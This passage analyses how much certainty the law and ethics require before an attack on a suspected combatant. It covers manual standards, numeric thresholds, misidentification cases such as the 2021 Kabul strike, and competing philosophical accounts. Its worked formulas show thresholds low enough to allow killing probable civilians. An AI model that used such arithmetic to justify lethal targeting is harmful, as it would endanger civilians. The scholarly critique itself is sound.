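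The manual is more definite in one example, which states that being a man of military age is not enough on its own to make someone a target. But the manual also lists intelligence estimates of where enemy forces are among the information a commander may consider, and these are in effect estimates of the base rate. A man's age and sex count for more where intelligence indicates many fighters and few civilians, but the manual does not specify how much more.

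Voss doubts that the new presumption changes how much evidence an attack requires. Under both editions, the commander needs information indicating that the target is a military objective. The presumption applies when there is no such information and doesn't set a threshold for how much is enough. A former targeting lawyer complains in Articles of War that military lawyers must now tell commanders to presume that a doubtful target is a civilian, but cannot say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption.

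### Law, policy and "near certainty"

Schmitt and Schauss argue that positive identification is a matter of policy, and that its wide use does not show that the law requires any specific level of certainty. States often put identification requirements in their rules of engagement that are stricter than the law of war, so a state that follows such a rule may not believe that the law obliges it to. Schmitt and Schauss also object to the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed threshold, whereas they think the certainty the law requires depends on the situation. Sari agrees on both points.

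If they are right, a soldier who fires at a target he thinks is probably lawful, without being reasonably certain, may be disobeying his orders without violating the law of war. Their argument is strongest as a point about evidence, since a military practice creates customary law only if states follow it out of a sense of legal obligation. The argument does not show that soldiers treat the phrase as flexible. Schmitt and Schauss say, based on teaching US and allied forces, that the phrase confuses people about their legal obligations.

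The law also judges an attacker by the information reasonably available at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on autonomous weapons, traces this to the "Rendulic rule" from the trials of German officers after the Second World War. The article compares an infantryman clearing a trench with a helicopter crew overhead. The infantryman can see and hear whether an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, and the law expects him to notice, but it does not expect as much of the crew. Two attackers can therefore apply the same standard to the same wounded man and reach different decisions that are both lawful.

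The strictest American standard was also a policy, which the White House issued in May 2013 for counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and away from active battlefields. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The second requirement covers harm to bystanders, which positive identification does not address.

Away from a battlefield, there is often time to keep watching, and being able to check easily is enough to raise the best threshold for acting. A standard this high therefore does not necessarily mean that the White House valued civilians more in one place than in another.

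Near certainty was a policy, so later presidents could change it without changing the law. Donald Trump's administration replaced the 2013 rules in 2017, and Joe Biden's issued its own in 2022. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses the Defense Department under Pete Hegseth, in Trump's second term, of deliberately weakening the safeguards that help troops comply with the laws of war. It says Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms meant to limit harm to civilians. Changes like these can affect how certain an attacker is in practice, even if the wording of the standard stays the same, because fewer people check the identification.

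### The phrases as numbers

None of these states has published an official number for its phrase. The table gives possible numerical readings of each phrase and shows what they would imply. The ratios come from the formula t / (1 − t), which assumes that the attacker's confidence is calibrated and that the attacker cannot look again.

| Standard | Where it appears | Possible threshold | Implied cost ratio |
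|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Norwegian manual | Just over 0.5 | About 1 to 1 |
| No substantial doubt | British manual | 0.67 to 0.9 | 2 to 1 up to 9 to 1 |
| Honest and reasonable belief | US manual | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1 |
| Reasonable certainty | French and Spanish manuals, US rules of engagement | 0.8 to 0.95 | 4 to 1 up to 19 to 1 |
| Near certainty | US counterterrorism policy of 2013 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1 |

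The ranges overlap so much that the wording alone can't show which country is stricter. A British officer who considers a 10 per cent chance of error substantial doubt will need 90 per cent certainty to attack, while a French officer who takes reasonable certainty to mean 80 per cent will need less. The choice of number matters most for the strictest phrase, near certainty. Reading it as 99 per cent instead of 95 multiplies the implied ratio by more than five.

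Studies of similar phrases suggest that people's readings vary at least this much. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed on the wording. As thresholds for action, those two figures would imply ratios of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1.

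Legal training does not remove the differences. In 1978, the US federal judge Jack Weinstein published a survey in which the judges of his own court put figures on the standards of proof they used. For "beyond a reasonable doubt", their answers ranged from 76 to 95 per cent. The lowest figure implies that convicting an innocent person is about three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and the highest that it is 19 times as bad. These judges had worked with the phrase for years and had time to think about it, so soldiers with "reasonable certainty" on a card are unlikely to agree more closely.

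A soldier's confidence, like a recognition score, can be miscalibrated. The ratio he acts on then differs from the one implied by his own confidence figure.

Voss thinks numbers are out of place here because commanders weigh doubt by experience and intuition, and because the acceptable level depends too much on the circumstances for anyone to set it before an operation. Michael Schmitt makes a related point in Articles of War, where he calls a single threshold for every attack an oversimplification. Each attack would still have some probability below which the attacker should have held fire, even if nobody writes it down.

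### How identifications go wrong

CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. People had often assumed that most civilian casualties were bystanders to attacks on real targets.

The figure is a share of casualties, so it does not show how often a positive identification was wrong. Suppose one force makes 1,000 attacks. Fifty hit misidentified civilians, killing one person each, and the other attacks kill 50 bystanders. Misidentification then accounts for half the civilian deaths, and 5 per cent of the force's identifications are wrong. If another force makes 300 such mistakes in 1,000 attacks and kills 300 bystanders, the share is again half, but 30 per cent of its identifications are wrong. To test "reasonable certainty", an investigator would need to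 know how many attacks there were and how many hit what the attackers thought they were hitting.

Many of the mistakes also happened in self-defence. CNA notes that US troops in Afghanistan found it hard to identify members of irregular groups, so they relied more on whether people seemed hostile or about to attack. The figure therefore covers decisions made under several rules and is not an error rate for positive identification alone.

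CNA's cases show how people become certain of something false. On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for the previous week, sometimes from nearby. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon on his back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

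The soldiers' recent experience may have mattered as much as what they saw. Suppose that groups of fighters were four times as likely as groups of villagers to be seen digging, bareheaded and with an apparent weapon. If three in four groups on that ridge were fighters, the probability that this group was hostile would be about 92 per cent, which would satisfy many readings of reasonable certainty. If only one in four were, it would be about 57 per cent. A week of attacks could easily lead the soldiers to assume that three in four was right.

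In February 2010, a drone crew followed two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours in Uruzgan province. Analysts watching the video from elsewhere told the crew that there were children, but the crew did not pass this on to the US ground team that was deciding whether to fire. Helicopters fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. The ground team may have been as certain as its rules required, given what it had heard.

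Misidentification kills soldiers too. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel marking friendly forces. They asked their controller, who told them no friendly troops were close. They decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. The pilots had noticed the right clue and checked it, but the controller's wrong answer made the correct explanation seem almost impossible.

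Another well-known failure came on 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, when a US drone strike destroyed a white Toyota in Kabul. US forces had followed the car for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing an attack for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported in November 2021 that the decision to strike had not violated the law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication.

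Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. It makes a threshold ineffective because an observer who reads every ambiguous stop or package as a sign of guilt grows more confident the longer he watches, whether or not he is right. Raising the standard from reasonable certainty to near certainty might only make him watch longer. To counter this bias, Said recommended measures to be taken before a strike.

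NATO's force in Afghanistan had some success in reducing such mistakes after 2009. According to CNA, planners began to use surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, so that troops were less likely to mistake it for a threat. They also made more decisions in advance, leaving fewer for the moment of firing. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to missions or to the force's own troops. A higher threshold alone would normally cause more missed targets, so the result suggests that better information accounted for much of the improvement.

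A force can't know whether "reasonable certainty" is right 70 or 95 per cent of the time unless it keeps records of what it attacked, what it believed and what it later found. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians is responsible for this kind of work. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the centre lost most of its employees and gave up a database meant to hold such records. At the same time, it was building an AI assistant to make the work faster.

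## How a required level of certainty is justified

Records could show how often judgments of "reasonable certainty" are right, but not how often they should be right to justify killing someone. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several answers, and they disagree most sharply about whether a target can be valuable enough to justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian.

### Weighing the gain against the harm

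Schmitt and Schauss defend a sliding scale, on which an attacker needs less certainty for a more valuable target. In their view, an attack is justified when

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH.

V_DE is the value of the desired effect, and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the value of the unintended harm to civilians or their property if the attacker has misidentified the target, and P_UH is the probability of that harm.

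A target's value depends on how much attacking it would change the fighting, so it can change from day to day. Cutting the enemy's communications achieves less if they have a back-up system. Attacking troops who are retreating in disarray usually achieves less than attacking troops who are still fighting.

Each probability has several parts:

P_DE = P_TI × P_KD × N

P_UH = P_TM × P_KD

P_TI is the probability that the identification is right, and P_TM is the probability that the attacker has mistaken a protected person or object for a military objective. P_KD is the probability that the attack kills or damages whatever it hits. N is the strength of the link between that death or damage and the desired effect.

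Suppose the attackers believe that an insurgent commander is in a certain house. Live video of him going in gives a higher P_TI than an informant's report from several days ago. P_KD is higher if the house is wooden, because a wooden house is more likely to collapse than a concrete one. N is low if the group can quickly replace him with another capable leader, but high if the attackers only need to disrupt its command briefly while they start their own operation.

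Schmitt and Schauss do not derive a threshold, but their inequality implies one. If p is the probability that the identification is right, the probability of a mistake is 1 − p. An attack is as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter in the same place, so P_KD cancels out, leaving

p × N × V_DE > (1 − p) × V_UH,

which rearranges to

p > V_UH / (V_UH + N × V_DE).

This is the earlier rule for the best threshold, with R equal to V_UH / (N × V_DE).

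| Suspect | Value of the effect, if killing a civilian counts as 1 | N | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Commander whom the group can easily replace | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Low-level fighter | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 |

With buildings, P_KD may not cancel. Suppose a missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a bunker but is certain to destroy an ordinary house. If destroying the bunker is worth four times the harm of destroying the house, the threshold is one in three, rather than the one in five it would be if P_KD cancelled, because the missile is more likely to destroy the building if the attacker has mistaken a house for a bunker.

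The best argument for the scale is that any fixed threshold gives strange results when stakes differ. Under a threshold of 0.8, an attacker would have to spare a man who was 79 per cent likely to be directing an imminent attack on a town, but could kill one who was 81 per cent likely to be an unimportant sentry. Schmitt and Schauss also appeal to the legal rule of proportionality, which limits harm to civilians near a lawful target. That rule can allow a great deal of expected civilian harm for a very large military advantage, and forbid even slight harm for a small one. They think uncertainty about the target calls for the same kind of comparison.

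They warn that applying their formulas mechanically would "badly distort our intent". They say nobody can put an exact figure on the value of an effect, although competent commanders usually have a sense of how important a target is and how likely an attack is to succeed. They therefore don't say how much certainty is enough, and the thresholds in the table are only illustrations. Even with this warning, the certainty they require keeps falling as the value of the target rises, and the only lower limit they discuss is the rule against acting on speculation.

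### Tiers borrowed from police law

Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, looks for a model in the US law of search and seizure. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and courts require more information for greater intrusions. Police can stop and frisk someone on reasonable suspicion, but to search a home they usually need a warrant, which requires probable cause. Corn proposes a similar scale of requirements for attacks, which Schmitt and Schauss summarise.

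| Target and setting | Information required |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and equipment, especially in conventional fighting | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally used for civilian purposes | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) |
| Unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities | Clear and convincing proof |

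Tiers are easier to teach than a formula. Corn cites Christian Cabaniss, a Marine battalion commander who told his troops before they deployed to Afghanistan that the decision to fire takes about three seconds, one to ask "Can I" and two to ask "Should I". Troops can learn in advance which standard applies to each kind of target, but they can hardly estimate two values and several probabilities in three seconds. Schmitt responds in Articles of War that well-trained professionals do most of this weighing intuitively.

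Cabaniss also said that killing a thousand Taliban would be a loss if it meant killing two civilians, because winning depended on the consent of the population. If each civilian death outweighs the deaths of 500 fighters, the sliding scale gives a threshold of 99.8 per cent for a single ordinary fighter. He probably did not mean the ratio to be exact, but his remark shows that the scale can be stricter than any of Corn's tiers if the attacker counts the military damage from killing civilians.

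Corn's lowest tier, reasonable suspicion, makes more sense as a measure of how much new information the attacker needs than as a required probability, since police can have reasonable suspicion about someone who is probably innocent. Corn describes his framework as setting the amount of information a commander must have to hold a reasonable belief about the target, and in conventional combat the base rate can provide much of the certainty needed. Suppose that 19 in 20 people in a trench line are enemy soldiers. A clue with a likelihood ratio of only 2 raises the probability that one of them is a soldier from 95 to about 97 per cent. In a town where one person in 20 is a fighter, the same clue raises the probability from 5 to about 10 per cent.

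On this reading, the tiers are compatible with a single high threshold for the final probability. They conflict with the sliding scale because they depend on the type of target and the setting. A commander and a sentry who both hide among civilians in the same town fall into the same tier, even if killing the commander would achieve far more.

Corn acknowledges that the analogy with police work has limits. He does not want domestic criminal law to govern battlefields, and he thinks any test will depend on the good faith of the person applying it. The principle he borrows, that greater intrusions need more information, also implies that killing should always need the most. Corn replaces the degree of intrusion with the consequences of a mistaken attack, but a mistaken attack on a person can kill a civilian in any tier. The tiers are easier to defend on the ground that mistakes are more likely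 in some settings than others.

### A floor that no gain can lower

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects that balancing would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. The formula does allow this, since it gives a threshold of 1 per cent if the benefit of killing a commander is 99 times the harm of killing a civilian. Even at a threshold of 20 per cent, a force that attacked 100 suspects who only just met it would kill about 80 civilians and 20 commanders, assuming every attack succeeded. Under the formula, the total benefit would equal the total harm, because this threshold implies that killing one commander is worth killing four civilians.

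Haque also thinks that balancing ignores the difference between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. This weakens the comparison with proportionality, which deals with civilians the attacker is not aiming at, whereas he does aim at a person he misidentifies. Schmitt and Schauss call the resulting death "unintended harm", since the attacker meant to kill a fighter. That description fits if the attacker was nearly certain, but much less well if he thought his target was probably a civilian and fired anyway.

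Haque therefore proposes a certainty floor, a minimum that no expected benefit can lower. Soldiers may not intentionally kill someone they believe to be a civilian, or someone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. According to Schmitt and Schauss, Haque's 2017 book, *Law and Morality at War*, sets the floor slightly higher than his article did. In the book, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and must be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief instead of suspending judgement.

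A probability alone cannot express that second condition. Suppose three in four men in a valley are fighters, and all a soldier knows about one man is that he lives there. The probability that he is a fighter is 75 per cent, but none of the evidence concerns anything he has done. A soldier who has watched him carry ammunition to a firing position might also be 75 per cent sure, but would have a much better case for believing that he is a fighter. As a loosely similar safeguard, Chernova and Veloso's driving agent asked for help in unfamiliar situations even when its confidence was high.

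Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts a minimum but sets it at a preponderance of the evidence. She argues that relying on beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. One practical problem is that two soldiers can watch the same video and form different beliefs because one is more suspicious. If the test is what the evidence supports, the result is the same for both soldiers. Haque's requirement that the belief be reasonable limits this problem, though it may not remove it.

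Ferzan also argues that a preponderance balances the values at stake correctly, if one ignores how many people are on each side. With one life on each side and equal weight for both errors, the earlier rule gives a threshold of 0.5. If sparing a fighter would lead to ten deaths, that rule would lower the threshold to about 0.09, but Ferzan's floor would not change.

Schmitt has supported something close to this floor. In 2016, on the law blog Just Security, he joined Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman in asking the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status in its manual. The presumption would apply when the preponderance of the evidence pointed to civilian status, or when the officer was not "fairly confident" that the person was a lawful target. In his 2023 post for Articles of War, Schmitt recalls this proposal with approval and then restates the sliding scale, without explaining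 how to reconcile them. If the presumption sets a minimum, the scale can move the threshold only above one half, which rules out an attack on a 20 per cent chance.

### Killing and letting die

Haque also lets the required certainty rise above his minimum depending on how bad the possible errors would be. He argues that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous person who then kills an innocent person.

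Schmitt and Schauss report Haque's example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier should attack only if he is "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level of certainty. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, he need only be "reasonably confident" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a substantially larger number, a reasonable belief is enough.

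Haque does not give numbers for these levels. The table below assumes that killing an innocent person is three times as bad as letting one die, and that the minimum certainty he requires is 60 per cent.

| Innocent lives lost if the attacker spares a fighter | Threshold if killing and letting die are equally bad | Threshold if killing is three times as bad | With the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
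| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The extra weight makes a difference in every row, but in the first row the floor overrides it.

Ferzan calls it impermissible double-counting to bring in the difference between killing and letting die above the floor. Counting a reason twice can distort a threshold. If an analyst makes killing three times as bad, then multiplies by three again because it is killing, the threshold with one life on each side rises from 0.75 to 0.9. Haque appeals to the difference twice, once against balancing in general and again above the floor. In the table, however, the weight enters the calculation only once, and the floor matters only when it is higher than the calculated threshold. When the two rules are combined this way, the same reason supports both without inflating either.

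She also thinks that the difference between killing and letting die, even if it belongs above the floor, deserves little weight when combatants owe each other associative duties, which are special duties that come from a relationship. If killing a stranger and letting a comrade die are each three times as bad as letting a stranger die, the weights cancel and the threshold with one life on each side returns to 0.5.

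A special duty to protect someone may not justify killing an innocent person to do it. A father may save his own child from drowning before he saves someone else's, but most people would not let him kill another child to save his own. The soldier's case is less clear because he doesn't know whether the person he would attack is innocent. He is choosing which of two mistakes to risk, and an attack may protect his comrades from a real fighter.

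### The wrong of taking a larger risk

The accounts so far concern when an attack is justified. In *Risky Killing*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2017) adds that when an attack kills an innocent person, the size of the risk the attacker took affects how wrong the killing is. He imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building for commercial reasons and kills Bruce, who is trapped inside. In one version, someone has checked the building and the chance that anyone is there is 1 per cent. In the other, Allie hears a voice that might be a television, and the chance is 80 per cent. Lazar thinks the second killing wrongs Bruce more.

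Lazar first infers a value from a probability, as in the implied cost ratio. Allie gets the commercial benefit whether or not anyone is inside. If she goes ahead when there is an 80 per cent chance that someone is, she treats avoiding an innocent death as worth at most 1.25 times that benefit. If the chance is 1 per cent, she might value it at up to 100 times the benefit. The first valuation shows far less respect for Bruce, and Lazar thinks the disrespect grows roughly in proportion to the probability.

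The inference is harsher for an attacker, who usually gains something only if the identification is right. Someone who fires when there is an 80 per cent chance that the target is a civilian has only a 20 per cent chance of any military gain. He therefore treats avoiding a civilian's death as worth at most a quarter of what he would gain by killing a real target.

Lazar's second argument concerns security, meaning safety from wrongful harm that doesn't depend on luck. By going ahead at 80 per cent, Allie shows that she would also go ahead at any lower risk, which leaves Bruce dependent on luck in all those cases. By the same reasoning, a force that adopts a low threshold in advance makes everyone who resembles a target less secure, including people it never attacks.

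Lazar argues that the larger risk makes Bruce's death a greater wrong, and does not just make Allie more blameworthy, as one might object. On Lazar's view, respect and security matter to Bruce himself, so his complaint is stronger when the risk was higher. This holds even if Allie regrets his death, because going ahead still shows that she was too indifferent to his life.

If Lazar is right, V_UH is not a fixed number, because the wrong of killing a civilian grows with the chance that the person is one. Suppose this wrong doubles as that chance rises from 0 to 1. The threshold for the commander then rises from 0.2 to about 0.3, and the threshold for the low-level fighter from 0.8 to about 0.82. The adjustment raises the threshold most where the sliding scale is most permissive, but the threshold could still fall close to zero if the commander were valuable enough.

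Lazar uses the agent's own probabilities, provided they are sincere and sane. This standard seems poorly suited to mistakes such as the Kabul strike, in which confirmation bias played a part. By Lazar's measure, an attacker who is sincerely 95 per cent certain takes a small risk, even if the evidence supports only 50 per cent certainty. Haque's requirement of a reasonable belief and Ferzan's test of the evidence would both catch that error.

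Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, asks whether deontologists can use expected values. Deontologists hold that an act, such as killing one person to give his organs to five others, can be wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. They also generally think that duties not to harm people are more demanding than duties to help them. Lazar thinks the arithmetic can accommodate these views, because the numbers in decision theory only need to measure how strongly reasons support each outcome, so V_UH can include an extra weight for killing.

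He does reject the common argument that maximising expected value is justified because it produces the best total over many decisions. For a deontologist, a good total does not by itself justify the acts that produced it. Even if the 20 successful attacks out of the 100 on suspected commanders brought benefits worth more than 80 lives, that would not settle whether the force had been entitled to kill the 80 civilians.

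Lazar wants a standard that determines which acts are permissible given what the agent knows, but he does not expect people to calculate with it in the moment. He notes, however, that engineers are already building artificial agents on probability and decision theory, and that these agents can process more information than people can. He warns that if deontologists don't develop their own decision theory, future AI agents "will all be consequentialists", choosing whatever has the best expected outcome.

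### Two suspects

Suppose a drone crew is watching two men in civilian clothes in a town where insurgents are fighting the government. The crew's evidence makes it 40 per cent likely that the first man is an insurgent commander and 70 per cent likely that the second is a low-level fighter. If either identification is wrong, the man is a civilian. Neither man is threatening anyone, and the crew has no time to learn more. As before, the benefit of killing the commander is four times the harm of killing a civilian, and the benefit of killing the fighter is a quarter of that harm.

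| Account | Suspected commander, 40% | Suspected fighter, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and Schauss's formula | Attack allowed (threshold 0.2) | Hold fire (threshold 0.8) |
| Corn, preponderance tier | Hold fire | Attack allowed |
| Haque | Hold fire (below the floor) | Hold fire (needs near certainty) |
| Ferzan | Hold fire (below the floor) | Passes the floor |

The sliding scale and Corn's preponderance tier lead to opposite decisions about both men. If the town were outside any area of active hostilities, Corn would require clear and convincing proof. If that means 75 per cent certainty, the crew would have to spare the fighter too. Lazar's adjustment would not change either decision under the formula, since it raises the thresholds only to about 0.3 and 0.82.

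The dispute about the commander is over whether benefit can lower the floor, and it applies only to a limited range of probabilities. If the crew became 65 per cent sure of him, Corn's tier and Ferzan's floor would no longer rule out the attack. Haque's standard probably wouldn't either, because he thinks a reasonable belief may be enough for an insurgent leader when the attacker cannot wait for better information. Below one half, only the sliding scale allows the attack, and Schmitt's 2016 proposal would rule it out.

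The expected harm from refusing to act below a floor rises with the stakes. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the suspect is the commander and, if he is, he will order an attack tomorrow that kills 50 people. Holding fire then leads to 20 deaths on average, while firing has a 60 per cent chance of killing a civilian. Defending the floor means accepting those 20 expected deaths. Anyone who rejects it has to accept killing a man who is probably a civilian, and must explain why the same reasoning would not also allow firing at 4 per cent certainty, which would still save two lives on average while killing an average of 0.96 civilians.

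Whether the crew may attack someone who is 70 per cent likely to be a fighter can depend on how much worse killing is than letting die. If sparing a real fighter would lead to one civilian death, and killing a civilian is as bad as letting one die, the threshold is 50 per cent and the crew may attack. If killing is three times as bad, the threshold is 75 per cent and the crew must hold fire.

### Danger to the attacker's own troops

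If the life at risk belongs to a soldier on patrol nearby, it still counts in all of these accounts. Schmitt and Schauss include benefits to the attacker's own operations in the value of the effect, and Schmitt cites the US manual, which includes risks to friendly forces among the relevant circumstances. In his example of the three armed men, Haque treats a threat to fellow soldiers like a threat to a comparable number of civilians. Ferzan's associative duties could make the soldier's life count for more when his comrades decide.

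Haque disagrees with the others about how much danger soldiers must accept to find out who the suspect is. In his view, they must take whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty, and hold their fire if they cannot or will not. Even after reaching it, they must take further precautions unless these would increase the risk to soldiers substantially more than they would reduce the risk to civilians. For example, if moving closer would raise the chance of a death in the patrol by 2 percentage points but cut the risk to a civilian by 10, the patrol should move closer. If the figures were reversed, it would not have to, provided it was already certain enough to attack.

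On the sliding scale, the same danger can instead favour firing without a closer look. A patrol under threat gains more by killing a real fighter, which lowers the threshold, and a closer look is less worthwhile when it is dangerous. At 70 per cent certainty, with one soldier's life at stake and both errors weighted equally, the formula allows the patrol to fire at once. Under Haque's rule, if 70 per cent is not enough, the patrol must either accept the danger of a closer look or let the man go.

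## When the values have no common measure

The patrol can use the formula to decide when to fire only if a civilian's life and a military gain can be measured on one scale. Schmitt and Schauss recount that some delegates negotiating Additional Protocol I objected to the draft proportionality rule because it required comparing "incommensurate values", meaning values with no common measure. These delegates feared that an attacker could override any protection for civilians by claiming a large enough military advantage. The conference adopted a proportionality rule anyway. The objection also applies to thresholds, because the implied cost ratio compares harm to civilians with military gain.

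A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that proportionality often compares "unlike quantities and values", but it found some cases easy. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing nearby. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same values in close cases, or even that two commanders with different training and experience always would. But their disagreement has limits, which restrict the thresholds anyone can defend.

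### Testing for a common measure

Philosophers use "incommensurable" in a weaker and a stronger sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In the weaker sense, people can rank two things but cannot say how much better one is. If people can say only that killing a civilian is worse than missing a fighter, the ratio is above 1 and the threshold is above 0.5, but they cannot say how far above. In the stronger sense, neither thing is better and they are not equally good.

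The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known example of the stronger sense in 1986. Someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. A small improvement to the legal career does not seem to make it the better choice, as it would if the two careers were exactly equal.

The small-improvement argument, as Chang (2002) calls it in *The Possibility of Parity*, can be applied to a targeting decision. Suppose a planner compares killing one civilian by mistake with letting 30 enemy fighters escape, and judges that neither is worse. She then considers letting 31 escape, which is clearly worse than letting 30 escape. If the civilian's death and the 30 escapes were equally bad, the 31 escapes would be worse than the death. She does not believe they are, so she cannot consistently think that the original two outcomes were equally bad.

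She can still judge extreme cases. She is sure that killing the civilian is worse than letting five fighters escape, and that letting 500 escape is worse than killing the civilian. Suppose she can't tell which is worse when 10 to 100 fighters would escape. If every escape is equally bad, she has no reason to reject any cost ratio from 10 to 100.

One explanation is that a correct ratio exists and the planner doesn't know it. Chang replies with the case of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and likes neither more. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. The taster is hardly missing any information, since the question is only how the drinks taste to her. Chang accepts that most hard comparisons are not about taste, and adds the example of a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes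 that neither shows more talent. The planner has less information than the committee, because she rarely knows what escaped fighters will do. Better intelligence might narrow her range, but it would not settle how to weigh a civilian's life against whatever the fighters do.

Another explanation is vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the question. The philosopher John Broome thinks "better than" has borderline cases too. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. On this view, it may be neither true nor false that 30 escapes are worse than the civilian's death.

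Chang's own view is that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that calling them equal seems wrong too. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors running from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the next in one respect. She thinks such a small difference cannot make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart if the one before was comparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too.

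These explanations matter to an agent mainly because they affect whether it may choose either option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two rules. Under "optimization", a choice is justified only if the option is at least as good as every alternative, so neither of two incommensurable options can be justified. Under "maximization", as the economist Amartya Sen uses the term, a choice is justified if no alternative is better. Maximization suits targeting better, because a crew with a suspect in view cannot avoid choosing when postponing the decision means holding fire.

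### A range of defensible thresholds

By the usual conversion, ratios from 10 to 100 correspond to thresholds from about 0.909 to 0.990. If the probability of a target is below 0.909, holding fire is better at every ratio in the range, and if it is above 0.990, attacking is. At 0.95, attacking is better if the true ratio is below 19, and holding fire is better if it is above.

The thresholds can lead to very different results even though they look close together. The table shows the average results for a sensor with a d′ of 3 that observes 10,000 objects, 1,000 of them targets.

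| Cost ratio | Threshold | Targets found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 500 | 12.2 |
| 30 to 1 | 0.968 | 357 | 3.4 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.990 | 221 | 0.7 |

A force that sets its decision threshold at 0.968 acts as if a wrongful attack were as bad as 30 missed targets, even if nobody has a reason to choose 30 over 20 or 50.

The ends of the range are less exact than the table suggests. A planner who cannot say whether 30 escapes are worse than a civilian's death is unlikely to be sure that 9 escapes are not worse, yet unsure about 10. Chang also argues, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that intervals of value cannot represent items that are on a par. If she is right, a range of ratios is only a rough model of the planner's judgement, but it still helps show which thresholds are clearly too low or too high.

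### Choosing within the range

A cautious force could adopt the strictest defensible threshold, 0.990. This resolves the disagreement in civilians' favor and is easy to explain. But it is not neutral, because it adopts the ratio of whoever gives civilian life the most weight. In the example, it gives up 279 targets to avoid about 11 mistaken attacks. The threshold also depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. If one more adviser makes a respectable case for a ratio of 1,000, it rises to 0.999. If the fighters the force does not attack go on to kill civilians, a lower threshold may protect civilians better.

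The force could instead let the agent decide the clear cases and refer every object with a score between 0.909 and 0.990 to an officer. With the same sensor, the officer would receive about 290 objects, about 96 per cent of them targets. Approving them all would give the same results as a ratio of 10 to 1, and refusing them all would give the same results as 100 to 1. Referral therefore helps if the officer can look again or knows how much a particular target matters. An officer who sees only the score also has to choose a ratio, and different officers may choose different ones.

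Some actions may be serious enough to rule out at any level of confidence. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) describes language-model agents that diagnose faults at charging stations and carry out repairs. An agent normally acts without approval if its confidence is at least 0.90. Between 0.70 and 0.85, it recommends a repair and waits up to four hours for approval. But it may never act alone on high-voltage contactors, grid protection relays, emergency stops, safety-related firmware or the systems that handle certificates and authentication.

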